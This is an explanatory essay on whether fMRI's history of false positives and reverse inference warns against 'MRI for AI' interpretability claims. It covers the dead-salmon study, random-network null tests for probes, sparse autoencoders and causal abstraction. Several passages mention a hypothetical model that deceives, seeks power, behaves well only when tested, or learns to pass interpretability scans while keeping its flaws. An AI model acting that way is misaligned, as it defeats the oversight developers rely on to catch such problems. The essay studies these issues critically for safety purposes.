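# Brain-Imaging Hype as a Precedent for "MRI for AI" Claims about Interpretability

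## What is an fMRI scan, and what is an "MRI for AI" supposed to be?

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes pictures of the inside of the body with a strong magnet and radio waves. Interpretability is a younger, separate field whose researchers try to explain the behaviour of a neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, from its internal workings. Some AI developers now say they want interpretability to provide an "MRI for AI". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, hoped for a "brain scan" that would find dangerous flaws in a model in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

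Since the early 1990s, neuroscientists have used one form of MRI to study how people think and feel. Their field went through false positives, overconfident claims of mind-reading and excited press coverage before criticism and reform followed. Whether that history is a warning for interpretability depends partly on which of two kinds of MRI scan people have in mind when they make the comparison, since the two have different uses.

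Structural MRI shows anatomy. Hospitals have used it since the 1980s, and it greatly improved the diagnosis of common conditions such as stroke, according to *Magnetoencephalography*, an article on another brain-recording method. A structural scan can resolve detail well below a cubic millimetre, and the tumour or bleed a doctor is looking for stays in place during the scan.

Functional MRI (fMRI) uses an MRI scanner to estimate brain activity indirectly, from changes in blood oxygen. It is mostly a research tool, and for a while it was very fashionable. In his 2008 review *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis counted four fMRI papers in all of 1992 and about eight a day by 2007.

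### From blood to a coloured map

The scanner's magnet lines up hydrogen nuclei in the brain. A radio pulse tips them over, and as they swing back they induce a current in a coil. This current is the raw signal. Haemoglobin in the blood weakens the signal only when it isn't carrying oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, blood brings them more oxygen than they use, so the concentration of oxygen-poor haemoglobin there falls and the signal rises. Neuroscientists call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

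The fMRI signal is slow. According to Lindquist (2008), in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data*, it starts to rise about two seconds after neurons become active and peaks five to eight seconds after their activity peaks. It then falls below its starting level for roughly ten seconds. A driver who swerves to avoid a crash reacts in about a fifth of a second, so the brain activity behind the swerve would be over before the signal visibly rose.

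It is also coarse. The scanner measures the brain in small blocks called voxels, typically 3 by 3 by 5 millimetres, and takes about two seconds to cover the whole brain. Lindquist's standard grid of 64 by 64 by 30 contains 122,880 voxels, many of which hold only background noise. A study records 100 to 2,000 of these whole-brain images per person, usually from 10 to 40 people.

fMRI gives a single number for each voxel, which contains a million or more neurons. Logothetis puts the count at 5.5 million for a voxel of 55 cubic millimetres, the average size he found in the most-cited fMRI studies of cognition. That looks too high by his own data, since he gives the density of human cortex as 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, or 1.1 to 1.7 million per voxel. (He may have mixed up two measures, because he also reports up to 100,000 neurons beneath each *square* millimetre of the brain's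 surface, and 55 times that is exactly 5.5 million.) The lower range also fits the "million or so" brain cells in Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*

One reading from one voxel means very little, so researchers compare readings taken under different conditions. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* describes a typical experiment in which a person lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds, and lies still again. Researchers then look for places where the signal was stronger during the task. Often they compare two tasks instead. To study reading, they might show real words in one condition and meaningless strings of letters in the other, hoping that the comparison cancels out the signal from seeing letters and leaves the signal from reading.

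That hope depends on pure insertion, the assumption that a single mental process can be added to a task without changing the rest of it. Logothetis thinks this assumption is all too often untenable. Someone looking at real words may also pay more attention or remember something, and the subtraction will include those differences.

Next comes the statistics. For each voxel, software compares the recorded signal with the signal that the experimenter would expect if the voxel followed the task. In its simplest form the model is

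y(t) = βx(t) + c + e(t)

where y(t) is the voxel's signal at time t, x(t) is the expected response (the on-off pattern of the task, smeared out to allow for slow blood), c is a baseline and e(t) is noise. The number of interest is β, the strength with which the voxel follows the task. Dividing the estimate of β by its uncertainty gives a test statistic, and a large one is evidence that the voxel responds. The software then moves to the next voxel and does the whole thing again. According to *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, this voxel-by-voxel procedure is the gold standard of fMRI research.

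Researchers then pick a threshold, colour the voxels that pass it and lay the colours over a picture of the brain's anatomy. *Compensatory Cross-Modal Plasticity Persists After Sight Restoration*, for example, contrasts blocks of sound with blocks of silence, runs thousands of tests, and sets the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the coloured voxels should be false positives. For group results, researchers also have to warp each person's brain to fit a standard template, and they commonly blur the data a little. The finished picture looks like a photograph, but its bright patches mark where a statistical test passed a chosen threshold, and the grey areas may have been active as well.

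Researchers still debate even the first step, inferring brain activity from blood. In December 2025, Samira Epp and colleagues reported (in a paper whose abstract Neuroscience News reprinted) that in about 40% of voxels with significant signal changes, the tissue's oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the signal. A reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of the mismatch to noise in the oxygen estimates. The signal, though still an indirect measure of brain activity, may therefore be more reliable than the 40% figure suggests.

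### What an interpretability researcher records and does

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them. The numbers the model computes as it processes an input are its **activations**. If a model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", every layer produces a list of activations, typically thousands of numbers long, for each word or fragment of a word. A researcher with access to the model can save all of these numbers exactly, whereas fMRI measures neural activity indirectly, through blood flow. But the raw numbers are opaque to a human reader, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Most of interpretability consists of ways to turn the numbers into something a person can understand.

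A **feature** is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers link to a concept. Early work on image-recognition networks found some features in single artificial neurons. Amodei's example is a "car detector" that responds when wheel detectors are active in the lower part of a shape. But most neurons in language models responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

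Researchers turned to **sparse autoencoders** to pull the patterns apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a weighted sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of that feature on the present input. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. In a made-up example, x might contain 4,000 numbers and the dictionary a million features, of which fifty are active on a sentence about San Francisco. A person or another AI model then reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and names it. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a brochure for business customers, gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, which was active when users asked about famous bridges in San Francisco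 or about red suspension bridges. Amodei reports more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's mid-sized models, and suspects that even a small model has a billion or more concepts.

Cammarata disputes this reasoning in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, arguing that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent jumble to weak tools and to design problems in an early image network, and claims that ordinary improvements to the design make 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, much of the untangling was unnecessary, and researchers can study a network's own neurons directly.

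A **probe** is a simpler tool that starts with a property the researcher already cares about. Suppose, in another invented example, that a researcher feeds a model 500 true statements and 500 false ones, saves the activations, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier learns weights w and a bias b, then computes a score, w·x + b, from each statement's activations x. A positive score means "true". If the probe sorts 95% of new statements correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. But the false statements may have used rarer words, and the probe may have learned to detect those instead. Probes find correlations but do not identify causes, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists this limitation among the field's unsolved problems.

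**Steering** directly tests whether a feature affects a model's output. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, so that x becomes x + αd, and observes the output. In 2024 Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way and let the public talk to the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", for a day. It mentioned the bridge in its answers to almost any question.

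A **circuit** is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular computation. For the Dallas question, Amodei describes a circuit in which the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and then "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". This explanation is more ambitious because it covers the steps by which the model reached its answer as well as the concepts present along the way. When Anthropic published its circuit-tracing tool in March 2025, it acknowledged that an expert needed several hours to analyze a prompt of only tens of words, that the tool only approximated the model, and that it missed attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others.

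Researchers have continued to develop new tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The descriptions read like plausible accounts of what the model is processing, and in the researchers' tests they became more informative during training. But the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so researchers still have to check the descriptions by other means.

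### What Amodei promised

Amodei's essay starts from the worry that developers do not know precisely why their models produce the outputs they do, and so cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive people or seek power. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against this, because a deceptive model would also behave well when tested. Amodei compares such testing to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

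Interpretability is supposed to provide the missing check. In the long run, Amodei wants developers to be able to run a "brain scan" on a state-of-the-art model, a checkup that would very likely find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and weaknesses that let users talk the model out of its safeguards. It would also identify the model's general cognitive strengths and weaknesses. In his analogy, a developer would scan the model, retrain it, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, and orders another MRI to see whether the drug is working. He expects tests like this to become a key part of how developers decide whether to release their most capable models.

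Amodei cautions in a footnote that a scan is useful only as an independent check. If developers train a model directly on the scan's results, they may teach it to produce good scans while leaving the problem in place. Even consulting the results repeatedly lets a little information about the scan influence training. So he recommends treating interpretability results like a hidden exam.

The essay gives a forecast for the field and a nearer target for Anthropic. Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). Anthropic's target was to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei saw a need to hurry because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, well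 before his forecast for the field. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved its emphasis from fully understanding the mechanisms of models to nearer-term safety work.

In April 2025, "MRI for AI" was an aspiration, and Amodei did not claim otherwise. He sensibly argued that the practice of "AI MRI" was too undeveloped for governments to mandate, since it was unclear what such a law should require. He asked instead for rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

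### Which scan?

Amodei's example of the doctor, the drug and the follow-up scan comes entirely from diagnostic medicine. A month earlier, Kahn (2025), in the business magazine Fortune's *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, had instead likened the company's circuit-tracing tool to the fMRI scans that neuroscientists use to find out which brain regions seem to matter most in different aspects of thinking. Anthropic's brochure similarly compares the company's methods to the MRI scans and electrical recordings that neuroscientists use to study the brain.

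These comparisons imply different capabilities. A diagnostic scan can support a decision about one patient because doctors have spent decades checking scans against what surgeons and pathologists later found, and have a fair idea of how often a given shadow is harmless. An fMRI experiment usually supports a claim about people in general, such as that a region responds more, on average, to words than to letter strings. Logothetis defends fMRI against those who dismiss it as a new phrenology, but he also wrote that it "is not and will never be a mind reader". He considers it excellent for forming hypotheses and able to settle which of them is right only in special cases.

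Fortune's comparison better describes what the tool did. Anthropic's researchers used it to learn that Claude picks rhyming words before writing the line that leads up to them, the sort of thing a cognitive scientist would like to know about people. They did not use it to check Claude for faults, and nobody could have used it to clear a model for release.

Amodei's comparison describes the use to which developers would like to put such tools, and here the medical analogy is under some strain. The flaws on his list are tendencies to lie, to deceive and to seek power. In humans, doctors do not find these on a structural scan. They are much closer to the things that researchers have tried, with a very mixed record, to read from fMRI. So the "MRI for AI" takes its reputation for reliability from structural MRI and its subject matter from functional MRI, and a reader who thinks only of the hospital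 scanner will expect too much. None of this shows that the goal is out of reach. A network is not a brain, and steering is already something that no MRI scanner can do. But the relevant precedent is fMRI, and its history raises some awkward questions for anyone who hopes to examine an AI model in this way:

- A brain scan involves around 100,000 statistical tests, and a sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features. How many impressive findings would turn up if there were nothing to find?
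- If a region is often active when people are afraid, does its activity show that this person is afraid now? Does an active "deception" feature show that a model is deceiving someone?
- Would a second team, given the same data, reach the same conclusion?
- Would the finding survive another scan of the same person, or another training run of the same network?
- Do pictures of glowing brains, and the words that go with them, persuade people of explanations that they would otherwise doubt?
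- Can any scan tell whether a particular person, or a particular model, is lying?
- What problems have developers actually found by looking inside their models, and could they have found them more easily from the outside?
- When neuroscientists set about correcting the exaggerations in their own field, which of their remedies worked?
- How much does it matter that a researcher can record every activation in a network and rerun it at will, when no neuroscientist can do anything of the kind with a brain?

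## Can these methods find patterns where there is nothing to find?

Both brain imaging and AI interpretability methods can find patterns where there are none. The best-known demonstration comes from brain imaging and began as an equipment test. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, Craig Bennett and his colleagues were preparing a study of people and wanted to test their scanner on an object with several distinct kinds of tissue. After they had scanned a pumpkin and a game hen, Bennett bought a whole Atlantic salmon, and the team ran the full experiment on it as well as the usual anatomical scans. They didn't look at the results until a good while later, when one of them was running a seminar on data analysis and wanted an example of how not to do it.

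For their 2010 paper, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead 3.8-pound salmon in a 1.5-tesla scanner. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, with rests in between, and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. They then fitted the standard voxel-by-voxel model to compare the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. The analysis found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

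A p-value below 0.001 sounds strict. If a voxel is not responding at all, noise will produce so large a test statistic less than once in a thousand tries. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes this as the usual standard in early fMRI studies, fifty times stricter than the one most scientists use. But the software runs one such test for each of about 130,000 voxels:

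130,000 × 0.001 = 130

If the tests are independent, a researcher should expect about 130 "active" voxels from noise alone. The chance of finding none is 0.999 to the power of 130,000, which is practically zero.

The salmon was smaller than a human head, so there were fewer voxels to search. On a 2009 conference poster, Bennett and colleagues reported that 16 of the 8,064 voxels they searched were significant, when the same calculation gives about eight by chance. The excess is not very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share some of their noise and the team had applied the usual slight blur, so false positives tend to occur in clumps. Requiring three significant voxels together is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks.

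### What the salmon did and did not show

Statisticians had solutions to this problem long before the fish study. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive in the whole brain below 5%, a researcher with 130,000 voxels would require a p-value below 0.05/130,000, or about 0.0000004. That is too strict for fMRI because it treats every voxel as an independent test, when the signals in neighbouring voxels mostly rise and fall together. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* warns that the correction makes researchers miss real activity. Other methods estimate how smooth the image is and use that to set a more suitable threshold. A more lenient approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported voxels that are false positives.

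Bennett and colleagues applied both kinds of correction to the salmon data, one controlling the chance of any false positive and the other controlling the false discovery rate. No active voxels remained at the usual threshold of 0.05, or even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

The salmon study was an argument against skipping the correction for multiple comparisons, which every major fMRI package already included and most researchers were using. Bennett and colleagues counted the relevant studies published in 2008 in five journals and found that 193 of 260 in *NeuroImage* (74%) had made the correction. The figures for the other four journals ranged from 60% to 75%. Correction was much less common in conference presentations, with 9 of 42 at one poster session using it. Bennett and colleagues also complained that some researchers corrected some comparisons and not others, depending on how the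 results came out.

Other counts of uncorrected papers differ. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction. Scientific American reports the salmon team's estimate that the uncorrected share fell from between 25% and 40% at the time of the poster to 10% by the time the study won an Ig Nobel Prize. The 10% and 41% figures are hard to reconcile because the periods overlap so much, although the surveys may have sampled different journals or counted different things as a correction. I would conclude only that a sizeable minority of papers had the problem.

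The salmon data gave the right answer when properly corrected for multiple comparisons, so the people who took the study as proof that fMRI is worthless were wrong. But this correction doesn't fix other errors, such as selecting voxels because they correlate strongly with some trait and then reporting that correlation as a finding. One fish is also weak evidence that such corrections work in general.

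Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson examined that last point in a 2016 paper, *Cluster failure*. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest, analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, and compared randomly chosen groups, about three million times in all. Any "activity" they found was false, and a working correction should have let some through in 5% of the analyses. Corrections that test each voxel separately mostly kept to that rate. Corrections that test whether a whole cluster is surprisingly large often did not, and the three most common software packages produced false positives up to 70% of the time. The packages assumed that the similarity between voxels fades faster with distance than it does in real brains.

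*Cluster failure* originally said that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, a number that newspapers repeated. The journal later published a correction that removed it, and Nichols put the number of papers using the most error-prone settings nearer 3,500. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out in a commentary that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample their images, which the original paper had not discussed. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols answered several such objections and explored the limits of their own work. The episode is more troubling than the salmon study in one respect, because the researchers who used the faulty corrections had followed their textbooks.

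### Pictures from untrained networks

Interpretability researchers can always create an equivalent of the dead salmon by giving a neural network random weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine the network's behaviour. Before training they are random, and the network can do nothing useful. Researchers can therefore run the same analysis on a trained network and on a random copy with the same architecture. The random copy serves as a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. If the analysis appears to detect the mechanism there too, something is wrong with the analysis or with the conclusion drawn from it.

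In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for a family of methods then popular in image recognition research. A saliency map is a heat map that is supposed to mark the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score for, say, "bird". More elaborate methods modify the gradient to give a cleaner picture.

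In one test, the researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones in stages, working back from the output, and redrew the map at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should degrade as the weights are replaced. The maps from plain gradients did, as did those from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even after the researchers had randomised the whole network.

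Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. These networks scored above 95% on their training images and no better than chance on new ones, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stayed the same, they could not have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

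Several methods gave mixed results. Maps from integrated gradients still looked like the bird after many of the network's layers had been randomised, although a numerical comparison that included the sign of each value showed almost no relation to the original map. Such methods in effect multiply the gradient by the picture, and a picture multiplied by noise still looks like the picture. The researchers got very similar images from an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no trained network.

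Leavitt and Morcos (2020) concluded in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that saliency methods "provided the answer we wanted to hear" whether or not it was true. They write that many of the methods failed. The original verdict was a bit narrower, since two methods clearly failed, two clearly passed, and the rest had unclear results.

The failures may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each picture contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks because it picked out the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Another re-run, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), had results closer to the original, since methods that leave the gradient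 unmodified did respond to randomisation. Many real pictures resemble a single bird on a plain background, with little else for any method to highlight. Such a picture may be an unfair test, but a user who sees a sensible-looking map of one still learns very little about the network.

### A hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) extends the comparison to methods that researchers use on language models. The paper uses "dead salmon" only for cases where a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. A misleading explanation of a trained network does not count.

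The opening demonstration uses BERT, an older language model from Google, with all its weights randomised. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. For every layer, they extracted the principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. They then tested whether each component correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and coloured the components with a p-value below 0.05. The resulting grid has bright patches, like a brain map. They deliberately omitted any correction for multiple comparisons, and do not expect the correlations to remain significant with one.

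Up to this point, the parallel with the fish is exact, and the same remedy applies. But the researchers also trained a probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. A stricter threshold will not necessarily remove this result, because a probe on a random network can be reliably better than guessing. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned something about sentiment.

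The paper's remedy is to change the comparison. Instead of asking whether a probe beats guessing, a researcher asks whether it beats the same probe on random networks. Let T_obs be the score on the trained network, such as the probe's accuracy. The researcher makes B random networks, repeats the entire analysis on each, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T_obs) / (B + 1)

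If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, p = 1/101, or about 0.01, which is the lowest value that 100 random networks can give. With 20 random networks, the lowest is 1/21, just under 0.05. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network along with the random ones, so p can never be zero. This is called a Monte Carlo test because it estimates what chance would produce by generating many random examples.

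The researchers tried it on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each time.

Sentiment probes trained on 1,000 IMDb sentences beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but in no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks. The gap between BERT and the random networks widened in the later layers, so BERT may contain something about sentiment that this test was too weak to detect. Still, researchers who made only the ordinary comparison with guessing would have reported success in every layer.

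In the part-of-speech task, the probes had to label each word in 500 sentences as a noun, verb and so on. Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat always choosing the most common label. Earlier researchers had also found that part-of-speech information peaks in the middle layers, so their finding still holds, but in a weaker form.

One experiment repeats part of a well-known study which suggested that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. They measured the results with R², the share of the variation in location that the probe accounts for. They randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment as it enters the network.

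The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above them. That gap is statistically overwhelming, though partly because the random networks differed so little from one another. The trained layers therefore add some geography, but much of the "map" was already in the embeddings. That part is not spurious, since the embeddings are also a product of training, and the choice of null model determines which part of the learning is measured.

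Other possible null models include partly trained networks, networks with only one block randomised, and shuffled labels. Some take very little compute. The test does not remove the original multiple-comparisons problem, though. At a threshold of 0.05, about one random network in twenty would pass, and a researcher who tests twelve layers has twelve chances of a false positive. A Bonferroni correction for twelve layers would require a p-value of about 0.004, and reaching that takes at least 239 random networks, so 100 are too few. For a sparse autoencoder with a million features, the same approach would take about 20 million random networks. A more practical option is to compare the best-scoring feature in the trained network with the best-scoring feature in each random one, which automatically accounts for the size of the search.

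### Why a random network is not an empty one

The scanner picked up only noise from the dead salmon, which could not have had thoughts about photographs. A random network is different because researchers give it real text, which it transforms consistently.

Suppose a random network turns the word "awful" into one arbitrary list of numbers and "wonderful" into another. It produces much the same numbers for "awful" each time, and negative reviews contain the word more often, so a probe trained on a few hundred labelled reviews can learn to associate those numbers with a bad review. The information about sentiment came from the reviewer, and the probe learned how it relates to the label. The network only preserved that information. Its activations therefore contain information about sentiment even though the network has not learned to represent sentiment.

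Adebayo and colleagues note that an image network's architecture lets it preserve edges and help with tasks such as removing noise from a photograph, even when its weights are random. An explanation that ignores the trained weights may still be a fair description of the architecture or the input. But it cannot help anyone who wants to know what a particular model has learned, such as a developer looking for signs of deception.

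### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large dictionary of features, could plausibly find patterns where there are none. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and two versions with re-randomised weights, one of which kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent code.

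Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write an explanation of each. They then showed Llama passages with certain words marked and asked it to judge from the explanation whether the marks were in the right places, which should be easy if the explanation is good.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the noise control scored near chance. Some standard measures of how well an autoencoder rebuilds the activations were also similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that these scores distinguished a trained one-layer network from a random one. Other researchers found a clear difference between trained and random networks on chess games. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is a harder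 case because words with distinctive meanings are also rare, so sparse patterns match concepts even before the network has processed the text.

The features themselves differed between the trained model and the untrained and randomised ones. In one of the paper's examples, a feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a randomised model, was active on the letters "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The Llama model's explanation of this feature was nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A feature in a middle layer of the trained model, by contrast, was active in phrases about economic development.

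To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers handle more abstract ideas. In the random models, features mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer. So sparse autoencoders do seem to find something in trained models that they don't find in random ones, and the researchers say they do not claim otherwise. They object that the average score, which developers of autoencoders use to measure progress, mostly does not reflect this difference.

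They also offer a partial explanation of why random layers leave so much behind. Suppose that the input x is a mixture of a few active concepts z, so that x = Dz for some fixed matrix D. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The result is still a mixture of the same few concepts, with different directions, so an autoencoder may be able to separate them as before. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which seemed to make the data somewhat sparser still in the researchers' small experiments. The researchers don't settle how much each effect contributes to the results in language models.

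*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. In some autoencoders, either the dictionary or the encoder was set randomly and kept fixed during training. On one test, which predicts a property of the text from five features at a time, these autoencoders came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones. Another version, whose dictionary could move only slightly from its random starting point, reconstructed the activations about as well as a fully trained autoencoder, and sometimes better. If a mostly random dictionary does nearly as well, a good score is poor evidence that the dictionary has found the concepts the model uses.

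### Does intervening help?

A probe or a feature only describes activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can still find patterns where there is nothing to find when they change the activations and watch what happens, as they do in steering.

They examined causal abstraction, an approach in which a researcher proposes a simple algorithm and tries to show that a network implements it. One of their examples uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which checks whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. It then outputs the other person's name.

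To test this, a researcher runs the network on one sentence, replaces the part of the activations that supposedly holds the intermediate step with the same part from a different sentence, and lets the network finish. If the replacement comes from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the answer should switch from Juana to Kristi. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

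The right part of the activations is hard to find because the step may be spread over many of them. Researchers therefore train an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts the activations h into new coordinates φ(h). They swap some of these coordinates, then convert back with φ⁻¹. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amount to rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and some concepts do appear to have a more complicated form inside networks.

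Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. Their main assumptions, which are fairly mild, are that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input, that some setting of each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network is big enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated φ can identify the input sentences, look up the algorithm's answer, and set the activations to values that produce it. In that case, φ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

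The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. On a small logic problem, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy with a random network. On the sentences about givers and receivers, it reached 100% with random language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect results from the start.

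Some results should reassure users of the method. When the researchers tested the map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low, so testing on new material catches at least some of these cases. For one of the algorithms they tried on the logic problem, accuracy stayed at around 50% whatever map they used, which they attribute to the map's limited capacity. Linear maps also gave much more sensible results. They came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say their intuition is that this favours linear maps, but they cannot justify it formally.

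*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that the maps the theorem needs look "rather gerrymandered" and must be very complex. Philosophers have long faced a similar puzzle about whether a rock implements every computer program, if we are free enough to choose which state of the rock stands for which state of the program. The natural response is to restrict that choice. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but there is no agreement on which restriction is correct for a network whose concepts may not be linear.

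A linear map is not a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (November 2026) reports that some linear maps also find "parasite" features, which link causally unrelated features of a network so that together they behave like the variable the researcher was looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The real feature may still exist elsewhere in the network, perhaps in a nonlinear form. A comparison with random networks might well miss this kind of error, because a parasite feature can be built from features that the trained network has learned.

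## Does activity in a brain region or a model feature show what the system is thinking?

Even when a pattern of activity is real, researchers can be wrong about what it means. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes a study in which people playing an economic game could punish players who let them down. The dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, was active when they punished someone effectively. Other researchers had seen the striatum respond to rewards, so the team concluded that punishing people is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum of rats during pup suckling than during doses of cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

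Reverse inference means concluding that a mental process is under way because a brain region linked with it is active. Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of it in fMRI papers, and admitted that nearly every paper in the field, including his own, used it to explain activity that nobody had predicted. AI researchers make a similar inference when they find an active feature labelled "deception", "fear" or "being tested" and conclude that the model is deceiving someone, is afraid, or has recognised a test.

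### Why the inference is weak

Poldrack sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. In this study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people were presumably using mental process X.
3. Therefore, people doing task A were using process X.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. There are clouds whenever it rains, but clouds don't prove that it is raining. The argument would be valid only if region Z were active when people used process X and at no other time.

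Clouds are still evidence of rain, of course. In Poldrack's example, it rains on 20% of days, the sky is cloudy on 30%, and it is always cloudy when it rains. The chance of rain on a cloudy day is then 0.2/0.3, or 67%. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule for how far an observation should change a belief:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

Here P(X) is the prior, the probability that the process is under way before anyone looks at the scan, and P(X | Z) is the probability once the region turns out to be active. The same rule is easier to use with odds. Multiply the prior odds by the Bayes factor, which is

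P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

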